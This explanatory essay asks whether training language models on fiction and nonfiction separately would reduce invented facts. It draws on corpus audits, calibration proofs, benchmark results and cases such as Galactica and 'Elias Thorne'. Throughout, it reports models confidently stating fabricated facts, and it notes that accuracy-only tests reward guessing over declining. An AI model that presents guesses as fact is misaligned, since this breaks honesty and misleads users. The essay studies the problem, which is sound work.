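# Separating fiction from nonfiction in language model training: would it reduce invented facts, and what would it cost?

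## What the proposal is and how fiction comes to be in training data

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words and includes encyclopedias, news and textbooks as well as novels, song lyrics and fan fiction. Such models sometimes state invented things as fact, perhaps because so much of the text they learned from was itself made up. The proposed remedy is to separate fiction from nonfiction in training. A developer could train one model on nonfiction and another on fiction, or at least exclude fan fiction archives (websites such as Archive of Our Own, where amateurs post stories about existing characters or real people) from the training data of any model that people will ask for facts.

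### What pretraining rewards

The first and largest stage of a model's training is pretraining. Developers cut the corpus into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and give the model a stretch of text with the next token hidden. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and nudges the model's internal numbers so as to make that token more probable in the same place. Over the whole corpus this lowers a quantity called the loss, which is the average of

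−log₂ p(next token | the tokens before it).

The loss on a token is one bit if the model assigned it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the idea of predicting the next word from the preceding ones to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. For decades afterwards, a language model was little more than a table of counts, such as how often "me" follows "Call" and how often "Ishmael" follows "Call me". Neural networks replaced the table and can handle word sequences that don't appear in the training data, but the task is still to predict the next word.

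The loss formula does not take into account whether a sentence is true. Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and a fantasy novel contains "The capital of the Ash Kingdom is Velmoor". If the model gives the last word of each a probability of one half, the loss on that word is one bit in both cases, and training pushes equally hard to improve the two predictions. To reach a low loss on a mixed corpus, the model must therefore predict both novels and encyclopedias well. It must also infer from the preceding words which kind of text it is continuing, and much of the argument over the proposal is about how reliably models do that.

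### Two kinds of false statement

A confabulation, which most papers call a hallucination, is a false statement that a model invents and presents as fact. For example, a user might ask for the birth date of a minor Victorian bridge engineer, which no document in the corpus contains, and the model might answer "14 March 1831". The model has learned from thousands of truthful biographies that such questions are answered with a day, month and year, so it produces a plausible combination rather than copying a date from a novel.

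Genre confusion is a narrower error, in which the model states something from fiction as fact or answers a factual question in the manner of fiction. For example, a user might ask whether any woman commanded a British frigate in the Napoleonic Wars and receive the name and ship of a captain who exists only in a series of historical romances. Because this error comes from specific texts in the training data, removing the romances would prevent this particular error.

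Removing fiction would not fix the engineer's false birth date, however. A corpus of pure nonfiction still lacks the date, and the model still learns the pattern from it, so ending the confusion between genres may not reduce the other kind of confabulation. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a concern among researchers that finetuning, a later and smaller round of training, may even increase hallucination when the training facts are correct but unfamiliar to the model. This concern is about finetuning rather than pretraining, so it bears on the proposal only indirectly, but it does count against the assumption that a model trained on true text will produce true text.

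### From BookCorpus to the crawled web

Fiction has been in these corpora from the start, largely for convenience. In the mid-2010s, a group at the University of Toronto and MIT wanted to match sentences in books with film subtitles. They downloaded free ebooks of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors, and named the collection BookCorpus. Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the files in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and found that the advertised 11,038 books included only 7,185 different books, many of which appeared two or three times. Their summary card describes the corpus as "Not a significant source of nonfiction." Romance made up 26.1% of the files and fantasy 13.6%, and a separate vampire category held 600 books.

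OpenAI trained the first GPT, in 2018, on BookCorpus alone. Google's BERT, a model from the same year that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, learned from BookCorpus and English Wikipedia together. By Roland and So's account, computational linguists liked the collection partly because it held complete texts with the sentences in order, which is a virtue that has nothing to do with fiction. So the first GPT was in effect a fictional model and BERT a mixed one, though nobody set out to compare the two diets. (Roland and So have since done so, by training BERT with and without the novels.)

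Fan fiction was in early training data too. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested which books various models had seen by hiding a character's name in a passage and asking the model to supply it. BERT got the name right 13% of the time for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which first appeared on fanfiction.net around 2009, and close to zero for every other book. Blocking the archive's web address would not have kept out a copy that reached the corpus as an ebook.

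Later training data also included commercially published books. For The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023), the writer and programmer Alex Reisner analyzed Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had used to train LLaMA and that also went into BloombergGPT and GPT-J. Reisner extracted the ISBN from each file and looked it up in a book database, identifying more than 170,000 of roughly 190,000 entries. About a third were fiction. Meta seems to have trained its later models on novels too. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Model 'Memorized' Huge Chunks of Books* reports research in which Llama 3.1 could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

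By then books were a minor part of the training data. Most training text now comes from Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web that a foundation regularly updates. Its crawler collects short stories the same way it collects recipes and returns policies, without anyone deciding to include them. Counting the stories takes separate work, which few people have done.

### How much fiction modern corpora hold

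Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the most useful count in *Organize the Web*. They had a large model label web pages by topic and separately by format, trained a small classifier to imitate those labels, and ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. One of the 24 formats is creative writing, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. They also measured how two popular quality filters, which score pages and keep the best, affect each format. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

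Anyone could run a similar count on *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open corpus of 24 trillion tokens whose documents also carry labels for their type, such as reference work or forum. For some other corpora, the closest available measure of fiction is a count by topic. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its Olmo models, sorted its web text into 24 topics but did not sort it by format, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) gives the number of Olmo 3 documents labeled Literature. For books, *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) provides about a million volumes from Harvard Library. Most of the volumes with known dates are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

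| Corpus | What the label covers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Common Crawl sample | Creative writing | 1.9% of tokens | Wettig and colleagues |
| Same, after the FineWeb-Edu filter | Creative writing | 1.3% of tokens | Wettig and colleagues |
| Same, after the DCLM filter | Creative writing | 5.4% of tokens | Wettig and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 pretraining data | Literature as a topic | 0.8% of documents (33 million of 3.89 billion) | Hamilton and Mimno |
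| Harvard Library books | Language and literature | 23.8% of volumes | *Institutional Books 1.0* |

None of these figures is a count of fiction. The creative writing category includes song lyrics and probably misses in-universe text, which describes an invented world as if it were real, because a fan wiki's article on the reign of a dragon king looks like a reference work. The Literature topic includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, but the labelling instructions put an excerpt from a novel about a first date under Social Life. Harvard's category includes both grammars and novels, and the library's own catalogue gave a form or genre for under a tenth of the volumes. Small classification errors can also distort a small share. If the classifier wrongly put one per cent of the remaining web text under creative writing, about half of the 1.9% would be error.

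The figures support an estimate that fiction is at most a few per cent of crawled text. The exact share varies fourfold with the choice of filter, though nobody chose the filter for its effect on fiction. Olmo 3's quality classifier follows the DCLM recipe, so its share may well be towards the upper end. Even a share of 1.9% would amount to about 150 billion tokens in the 8-trillion-token web pool described in *Olmo 3*, on the order of a hundred times the size of BookCorpus. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, call the narrative make-up of such corpora "largely unexplored". Their study cannot give an overall share because it deliberately oversamples narrative, and it measures storytelling of any kind, including true anecdotes on personal blogs.

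Fiction also enters through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. Fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons was among the dominant subjects. About three quarters of the stories derive from WildChat, a set of logged ChatGPT conversations, so presumably a chatbot wrote much of this fan fiction at users' request, and it didn't come from an archive.

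In the same paper, 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four current models contained at least one of eleven words, among them "lighthouse" and the name Elias. Yet only 3.8% of the stories in the post-training data for Olmo 3, one of the four models, contain any of these words. This finding concerns how models write stories, not what they assert as fact, but it shows that a small share of the training data doesn't necessarily mean a small influence.

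### Three versions of the proposal

The proposal seems to be discussed mostly informally, and the relevant published research was usually done to answer other questions. The proposal also has different versions, which depend on different conditions to succeed.

The simplest approach is to leave fiction out and train a factual model on the rest. The narrow form excludes only the fan fiction archives, which a developer can block with a short list of web addresses. Any such list would miss amateur stories on small personal sites. In their sample, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. The broad form, which excludes all fiction, needs a classifier to identify it.

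Developers tend to keep fiction in training data. Roland and So report that engineers commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations, and that this belief is mostly unexamined. A little evidence favors using less fiction. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different blends of web text and used the results to predict the best blends for two tests. Creative writing fell from 1.9% to 0.4% in the blend for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and to 1.0% in the blend for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Stories may therefore contribute little to test scores, but the experiment did not measure confabulation.

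A second version of the proposal keeps all the training data but splits it between a factual model and a fictional model. A component called a router sends each request to one of them. In principle, the system as a whole loses nothing, but some requests need both models. Someone might want a short story set during the 1683 siege of Vienna with the dates and commanders right, and the router can send that request to only one model.

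In the third version, the developer trains one model on both fiction and nonfiction, giving each training document a source label for the kind of text it is. When the model is in use, the operator sets the label to nonfiction. Publishers already label fiction in a similar way. One of the Books3 files that The Atlantic prints, for example, opens with the customary notice that the book is a work of fiction. But models train on text in windows. With the 2,048-token windows that Wettig and colleagues used, a novel of 100,000 tokens makes about 49 pieces, and only the first contains the notice, so a developer would have to repeat the label on every piece.

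The closest thing to a worked-out proposal of this third kind is a forum essay, *Dream, Truth, & Good*. It suggests pretraining with information about each text's author and date, encoded as lists of numbers that the developer can later set. Further training would then create one special "author" who knows as much as possible, while keeping the model's ability to write as anyone else. The essay doesn't specifically separate fiction from nonfiction, but the same method would work for that.

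A commenter on the essay objects that this would produce more hallucination. Suppose a model is continuing a text by an all-knowing author, and the prompt is "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?" The likely continuation is a number, because such an author would know the answer, even though the model has no access to it. The objection seems to me to apply to plain nonfiction labels too, since encyclopedias also rarely contain admissions of ignorance. A label can indicate what kind of text to produce without indicating the limits of the model's knowledge.

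### What would have to be true

Some rough arithmetic shows what the proposal depends on. Say a mixed model gives E false answers per hundred questions, fiction is responsible for a share s of them, and the developer manages to remove a share r of the fiction. Suppose also that the harm shrinks in step with the fiction, which the lighthouse stories give some reason to doubt. The new rate is then

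E × (1 − s × r) + L,

where L stands for fresh errors that the model makes because it lost something useful along with the stories.

If E is 10, r is 0.9 and fiction causes a tenth of the false answers, the rate falls to 9.1 at best, and 0.9 new errors per hundred questions would cancel the gain. If fiction causes six tenths, the rate falls to 4.6 at best, and the developer can accept much larger losses. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the proposal requires. Fiction has to cause a sizeable share of confabulations, someone has to be able to separate it from other text, and the losses have to be tolerable, both in new errors and in things the model can no longer do. Labelling largely avoids these losses because the text stays in the training data, but the model has to keep to the label when a user asks a question.

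## Why a model trained only on true text still invents facts

The best understood reason that models invent facts applies even when every sentence in the training data is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model trained on error-free data must still invent some kinds of facts at a certain minimum rate if it predicts text well.

### The argument from calibration

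The proof concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule connects to other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what they ate for lunch last Tuesday. Simple arithmetic isn't arbitrary because a model can learn the rules, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors there.

The proof also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model writes. If a calibrated model produces each statement in some group about once in a million documents, those statements each appear, on average, about once in a million documents of real text.

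Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If a model gave a group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so a model near the minimum loss can't overestimate the group's probability by much. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after post-training, although multiple-choice calibration is only a rough measure of calibration over free text.

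No corpus contains every fact, so some of the facts in the next batch of text will be new. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share in advance. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log. About a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of species not yet in the log. The equivalent figure for a corpus is the single-occurrence rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions of facts of that kind.

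A calibrated model has to assign some probability to those new facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in real text are missing from the corpus, a model that gave almost no probability to unfamiliar birthdays would predict real text badly. But the model can't distinguish true unfamiliar birthdays from false ones, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one. Nearly all the probability it assigns to unfamiliar birthdays therefore goes to false ones. This does no harm when the model is only predicting text, but when someone uses it to write, about a fifth of the birthdays it produces would be false.

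In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ,

confabulation rate ≥ S − M − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

S is the single-occurrence rate, n is the number of mentions, and M is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the ratio of true statements to false ones of the same kind, which the formula includes because an invented statement may happen to be true. The last term allows for an unrepresentative corpus. For a 99% guarantee, δ is 0.01, and the last two terms are 300R and about 6.2/√n.

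The bound also assumes that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the assumption about frequency, the bound rules nothing out once the corpus is large enough.

### Ten thousand birthdays

If a corpus has 10,000 sentences that each correctly state someone's birthday, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear only once, S is 20%. If users ask about people as often as real text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A perfectly calibrated model that always answers with a date has to guess on those questions, and a guess is right one time in 365. Its expected error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

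The 2,000 birthdays mentioned only once indicate how many other birthdays the corpus missed. They aren't necessarily errors themselves, since the model may remember all of them. S is their share of all mentions, not of all people. If the corpus covered 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and 8,000 five times each, it would contain 42,000 mentions and S would be only 4.8%.

The 20% is not guaranteed either. For birthdays R is 1/364, so the third term in the formula is 0.82 and the 99% bound falls below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that suits birthdays better. It replaces 300/364 with 2/364, but its sampling term is (35 + 6 ln n)/√n, which is 0.90 for 10,000 mentions, so this bound also falls below zero. With more mentions, S still at 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% at a million mentions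 and 18% at a hundred million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly S, so the bound is close to the best achievable rate.

Deleting every novel from this corpus would leave the expected error rate at 19.9%, because the birthday sentences were all in nonfiction. All 10,000 would remain, and 2,000 of them would still be the only mention of a person's birthday. Under Kalai and Vempala's bound for a corpus with several kinds of fact, the rate for birthdays depends on how often birthdays recur, whatever else the corpus contains. In another corpus, deleting fiction could even raise the rate. If an admiral's birthday appears only in a biography and in the author's note of a historical novel, removing the novel leaves that birthday with a single mention.

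Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with models trained only on true statements. They sampled 10,000 film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They then trained very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They varied the single-occurrence rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the rate increased, the share of false records in the models' output rose in roughly a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was less steep than it would have been for a perfectly calibrated model because miscalibration also rose, and the formula subtracts it.

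Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced confabulation by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about things they had seen. The reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. Repeating examples conflicts with the usual practice of deleting duplicates from a corpus. The result also suggests that a developer who wants fewer confabulations should look at how often each fact recurs in the corpus before looking at how much fiction it contains.

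### Why later training doesn't remove the errors

The 2025 paper generalizes the result by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging them. Suppose someone assembles a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. They then use the model as a judge, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

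error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/F − M,

where V is the number of valid statements and M is again a measure of miscalibration.

In the birthday case, a model that has no information about a person's birthday and always answers gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong about the true half of the pile, which makes its error rate one half. Doubling that rate gives one, so the model must be wrong nearly every time it writes such a birthday.

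The comparison also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that separate valid text from invalid, but some have more trouble counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, whereas the related model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, reliably found one. Neither case depends on fiction in the training data. The paper lists false statements in the training data as a further cause of errors but doesn't analyze it formally, because models can obviously copy errors.

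None of this makes confabulation inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never invent anything. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but users don't need an assistant to predict text. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors largely on the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

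They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the instructions are to answer only when more than 90% confident, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only above that level of confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, their follow-up in Nature (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also addresses the idea behind a factual model. Their analysis contradicts what they call the "natural conjecture" that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of admitted ignorance would resolve most hallucinations.

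### Galactica

Meta came close to training a model only on factual text. *Galactica* (2022) describes a model for scientists, trained on a curated corpus instead of a general web crawl. The corpus held more than 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes, along with encyclopedias, scientific websites and data on millions of compounds and proteins. Galactica beat existing models on MMLU and on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

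Meta opened a public demonstration in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days. Users had posted examples of fluent nonsense, including invented papers credited to real scientists and an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space. Some of them had set out to make the model fail, and Meta trained no twin with novels added, so nobody can tell whether fiction would have made it worse. The episode does show that a corpus of scientific text is not enough to prevent confabulation. (A model trained on Wikipedia alone also produces invented encyclopedia sentences.)

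The birthday argument doesn't fully explain the invented papers. Most papers appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala expect few of them to appear only once in the training data. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. *Galactica* reports that the distribution of its models' predicted citations came closer to the real one as the models grew. But a model can match how often each author or topic appears and still produce a reference that doesn't exist.

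### How often current models confabulate

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, obscure factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to reply if its answers disagree. The paper gives each model's score with and without a one-point penalty for errors, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

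| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but rarely declined to answer. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 97% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering correctly and declining instead of guessing therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, and a developer can improve one without the other. The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds without any change to the training data, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by ten percentage points. Anyone proposing to remove fiction should compare the expected gain with that two-thirds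 reduction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that a developer judged on accuracy alone would reject the safeguard.

The pattern continued into 2026. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, this was the highest score of any model at the time. When GPT-5.5 lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time, or on about 37% of all questions. Both tests focus on hard questions, so models probably give wrong answers much less often in everyday use.

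### Finetuning on verified text

A developer could also leave pretraining unchanged and finetune the finished model on fact-checked text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares this with finetuning the model on its own writing. The researchers used three models with about seven billion parameters each, from the Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma families. The subjects were biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

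The researchers took the verified text from Wikipedia. For the alternative, they had each model write about the same subjects, then split its answers into single claims. They passed each claim through the model and used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether the claim was true. They discarded the claims that failed, joined the rest into new training text and finetuned the model on it. They then asked every model about new subjects and counted how many of its claims the reference articles supported.

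On biographies, 29.6% of the Mistral model's claims were supported before finetuning. Finetuning on verified text raised the figure to 54.9%, and finetuning on the model's own filtered text instead raised it to 76.6%. For Llama 2, the figures were 31.6%, 32.9% and 65.9%. Finetuning on verified text still gave better results than no finetuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. Both exceptions involved plots, and Llama 2's accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after training on correct plot summaries.

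The likely explanation is again unfamiliarity. Finetuning on true claims about subjects that rarely appeared in pretraining teaches the model to make detailed claims even when it has learned nothing to base them on. Text the model generated itself contains more errors but stays closer to what it had already learned. Choosing claims with the probe instead of checking them against documents generally helped most with rarer subjects, which supports this explanation.

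Part of the improvement came from models writing less. After finetuning on verified biographies, the Mistral model's answers fell from about 63 claims to 10, and it declined 26.9% of requests, up from 1.2%. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before finetuning and fewer than six afterwards. The experiment used older, small models and is weak evidence about pretraining, when every subject is unfamiliar at first. But it shows that replacing less accurate training text with more accurate text can make a model less accurate.

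### Falsehoods in nonfiction

In practice, a nonfiction corpus would still contain false statements. Removing fiction would leave in propaganda, fake news articles and honest mistakes, because they are all written as nonfiction. It would also leave in text that was true when written but has since become false.

In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported on a test it had begun in February. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. As evidence it linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

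This example is more relevant to the proposal than most of the others. Many of the 39 errors involved identifying an image or a video, and some concerned news too recent for any training corpus to contain. Full Fact didn't say how many answers it checked, so the error rate is unknown. Google said the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI said it didn't reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience. Chatbots can also pick up falsehoods from pages they find while answering, which no change to the training data would prevent.

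Other tests had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did well. Full Fact staff scored chatbots' answers to 22 questions over ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, no chatbot repeated the central falsehood. However, some chatbots presented outdated information as current.

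### What the bound leaves open

Separating fiction from nonfiction could still reduce invented facts. Kalai and Vempala's theorem sets a minimum for errors from one source but no upper limit on total errors. It also assumes a corpus with no false statements, so it doesn't cover errors caused by falsehoods in the data. Kalai and Vempala write that such falsehoods are "certainly" a factor in hallucination, and according to the 2026 article, the rate should be higher when the data contain errors. Fiction could therefore add errors above the minimum, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

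The statistical argument also has little bearing on facts that appear many times in the training text. It doesn't imply that a model must get the date of a famous battle wrong. If models do make such mistakes, the cause lies elsewhere. One possible cause is training on many novels that change the date to suit the plot.

Fiction's share of the errors may also grow as assistants improve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says that models can avoid hallucination by declining to answer when uncertain. That works for the missing birthday, where the model's probability is spread over hundreds of dates. It would work less well for a fictional frigate captain whose name and ship appear in a dozen romances, because the model may name him with high confidence. Suppose a model makes ten errors per hundred questions and one of them comes from fiction.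 If better training halves the other nine and leaves that one, fiction's share rises from 10% to about 18%.

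## How fiction gets into factual answers, and how well models keep the two apart

A model that names the frigate captain from the romances has learned about him from novels. Fiction also gets into factual answers in other ways, and removing novels from the corpus would do little about some of them. Authors sometimes present invented material as fact, as in an encyclopedia article about a country that doesn't exist. A model may confuse real people with characters who share their names, or with fictional versions of themselves. It may also have learned to invent a suitable character wherever one is missing, as a storyteller would. And an assistant that searches the web while it answers may find a story, whatever its training data contained.

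### Inventions written as fact

The SCP Foundation is a website where volunteers collaborate on horror fiction written as an institution's records of the monsters and haunted objects it keeps locked up. In-universe text like this has little of the dialogue and scene-setting that a model could use to recognize a novel. Hoaxes and some satire have even less, because their authors want readers to believe them, at least briefly.

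Researchers can test whether models absorb such text by training them on made-up events that appear nowhere else. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent about a hundred events and write them up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They avoided fantasy and science fiction so that the documents would resemble ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama and Gemma models further, with about 5% of the samples coming from the invented documents and 95% from real web text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the events, using only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents.

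The models learned the inventions quickly. Their accuracy on the questions rose within about 500 training steps, and it rose more in larger models. A model trained on the web text alone did not improve. The models learned least from plain lists of the invented facts, even though they had memorized the lists almost perfectly, and learned more from a variety of documents about each event. This suggests that models learn an invention best when many different texts retell it, which is roughly what fans do with a popular fictional world.

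Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. Part of the gain must therefore come from something more general, such as learning what kinds of things GPT-4o tends to make up, or from overlap between supposedly separate events. So the scores overstate how many individual invented facts the models learned.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tracked how well the models predicted the right answers to real trivia questions. The loss on those answers rose gradually during training, but it rose about as much in the model that saw only web text, so training on the invented events caused no visible extra damage. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers measured loss on the answers, not how many the models got right. They had also designed the events to have no connection with the real world, so nothing in the documents contradicted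 a trivia answer in the way that a novel does when it changes the date of a battle.

Human readers also pick up false facts from stories. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the world, then take a general knowledge test. The true claims helped readers answer correctly, but the false ones misled them. Readers also tended to think they had already known what the stories told them. These people knew they were reading fiction, so knowing a text's genre doesn't fully protect a reader from its errors. The comparison with language models is loose, because a person reads a few stories after a lifetime of other experience, while a model has only text.

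Removing the source documents from the training data could in principle stop models from learning inventions of this kind, but those documents are hard to find. A developer can block the SCP Foundation or a well-known satirical newspaper by web address, but a classifier that looks for the features of a story is likely to let an imitation news report through. Blocking only the fan fiction archives would miss most of this material.

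### Names shared by real and invented people

Fan fiction archives host stories that attach invented marriages, illnesses and quarrels to the names of living actors and musicians. If a person rarely appears in the news, such stories could make up much of the training text about them. The same can happen to someone who shares a name with a fictional character.

Google places AI Overviews, short summaries written by a language model, above many of its search results. According to PC Gamer, the novelist Chuck Wendig found that one of these summaries credited him with a nonexistent cat named Boomba, citing a site called Wengie Wiki. A later summary cited a blog post in which Wendig joked about a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. The first mistake looks like a confusion between two similar names, and the second came from taking a joke about a real person literally.

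Both errors came from pages that Google's search had found, so they don't show what training on stories about Wendig would do. It is hard to find clear cases of fan fiction about a real person passing from training data into an answer, partly because few developers publish their training data. Removing the stories should still prevent any such errors, and this may be the best argument for excluding the fan fiction archives in particular. It would not stop a model from confusing two real people who have the same name.

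### Filling a gap with a character

In early 2026 the software engineer Daniel May noticed that chatbots kept telling stories about a man named Elias Thorne, who might be a clockmaker, a lighthouse keeper or a librarian. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that people began searching Google for the name only in late 2025, and that it has since spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. IFLScience also found this stock character listed as the author of an alternative guide to cancer treatment, where a reader would expect a real expert.

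These reports are based on Hamilton and Mimno's study of lighthouse stories. They counted only first names, so their figures cover Elias but not Thorne. Elias appears in 26.5% of the 20,000 stories they collected, and 2,428 times per million words. The rate per million words is 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, 4.0 in the fiction they identified in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and 52.7 in the stories in its post-training data. The usual words of the lighthouse stories are about as rare in amateur Reddit stories as in the novels. The chatbots evidently didn't pick up the name by imitating typical human fiction, and deleting every novel from the corpus would remove very few uses of it.

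Post-training is the more likely source of the stock words. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the share of stories with at least one of the eleven words rises from 3.0% in the example conversations to 8.0% in the pairs of better and worse answers and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good output. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they leave the question to future work.

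Some press coverage was less cautious. Prada (2026), in *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne*, treats this explanation as close to settled and says Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in nearly two thirds of the stories, but the paper's 66.6% figure covers stories that contain some combination of Elias, a lighthouse and a keeper. Gizmodo names the ChatGPT logs in WildChat as a possible source, but only 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat contain a stock word, a lower share than in most other post-training sources.

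So the study shows that models have a strong default when asked to invent a character, but not that they use the same default to fill gaps in factual answers. No one seems to know how Thorne came to be named as the author of a cancer guide. A publisher may have asked a chatbot for a pen name, in which case the chatbot followed the request and the publisher deceived readers.

The other well-known case from 2026 involves quotations. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent people as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact the site, News-USA Today published another story quoting an executive director who also doesn't exist.

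There is no evidence that these experts are modeled on minor characters in novels. EFF leaves open whether the site used AI. If it did, journalism alone would explain the result. News articles about digital rights routinely quote a named person from an advocacy group, and a model trained only on news would learn to include such a quote. By the calibration argument, it would often invent a person when it had no real one to draw on. An EFF post from September 2025 describes other outlets attributing invented statements to real EFF staff, such as Eva Galperin, so quotes can be fabricated without any made-up character.

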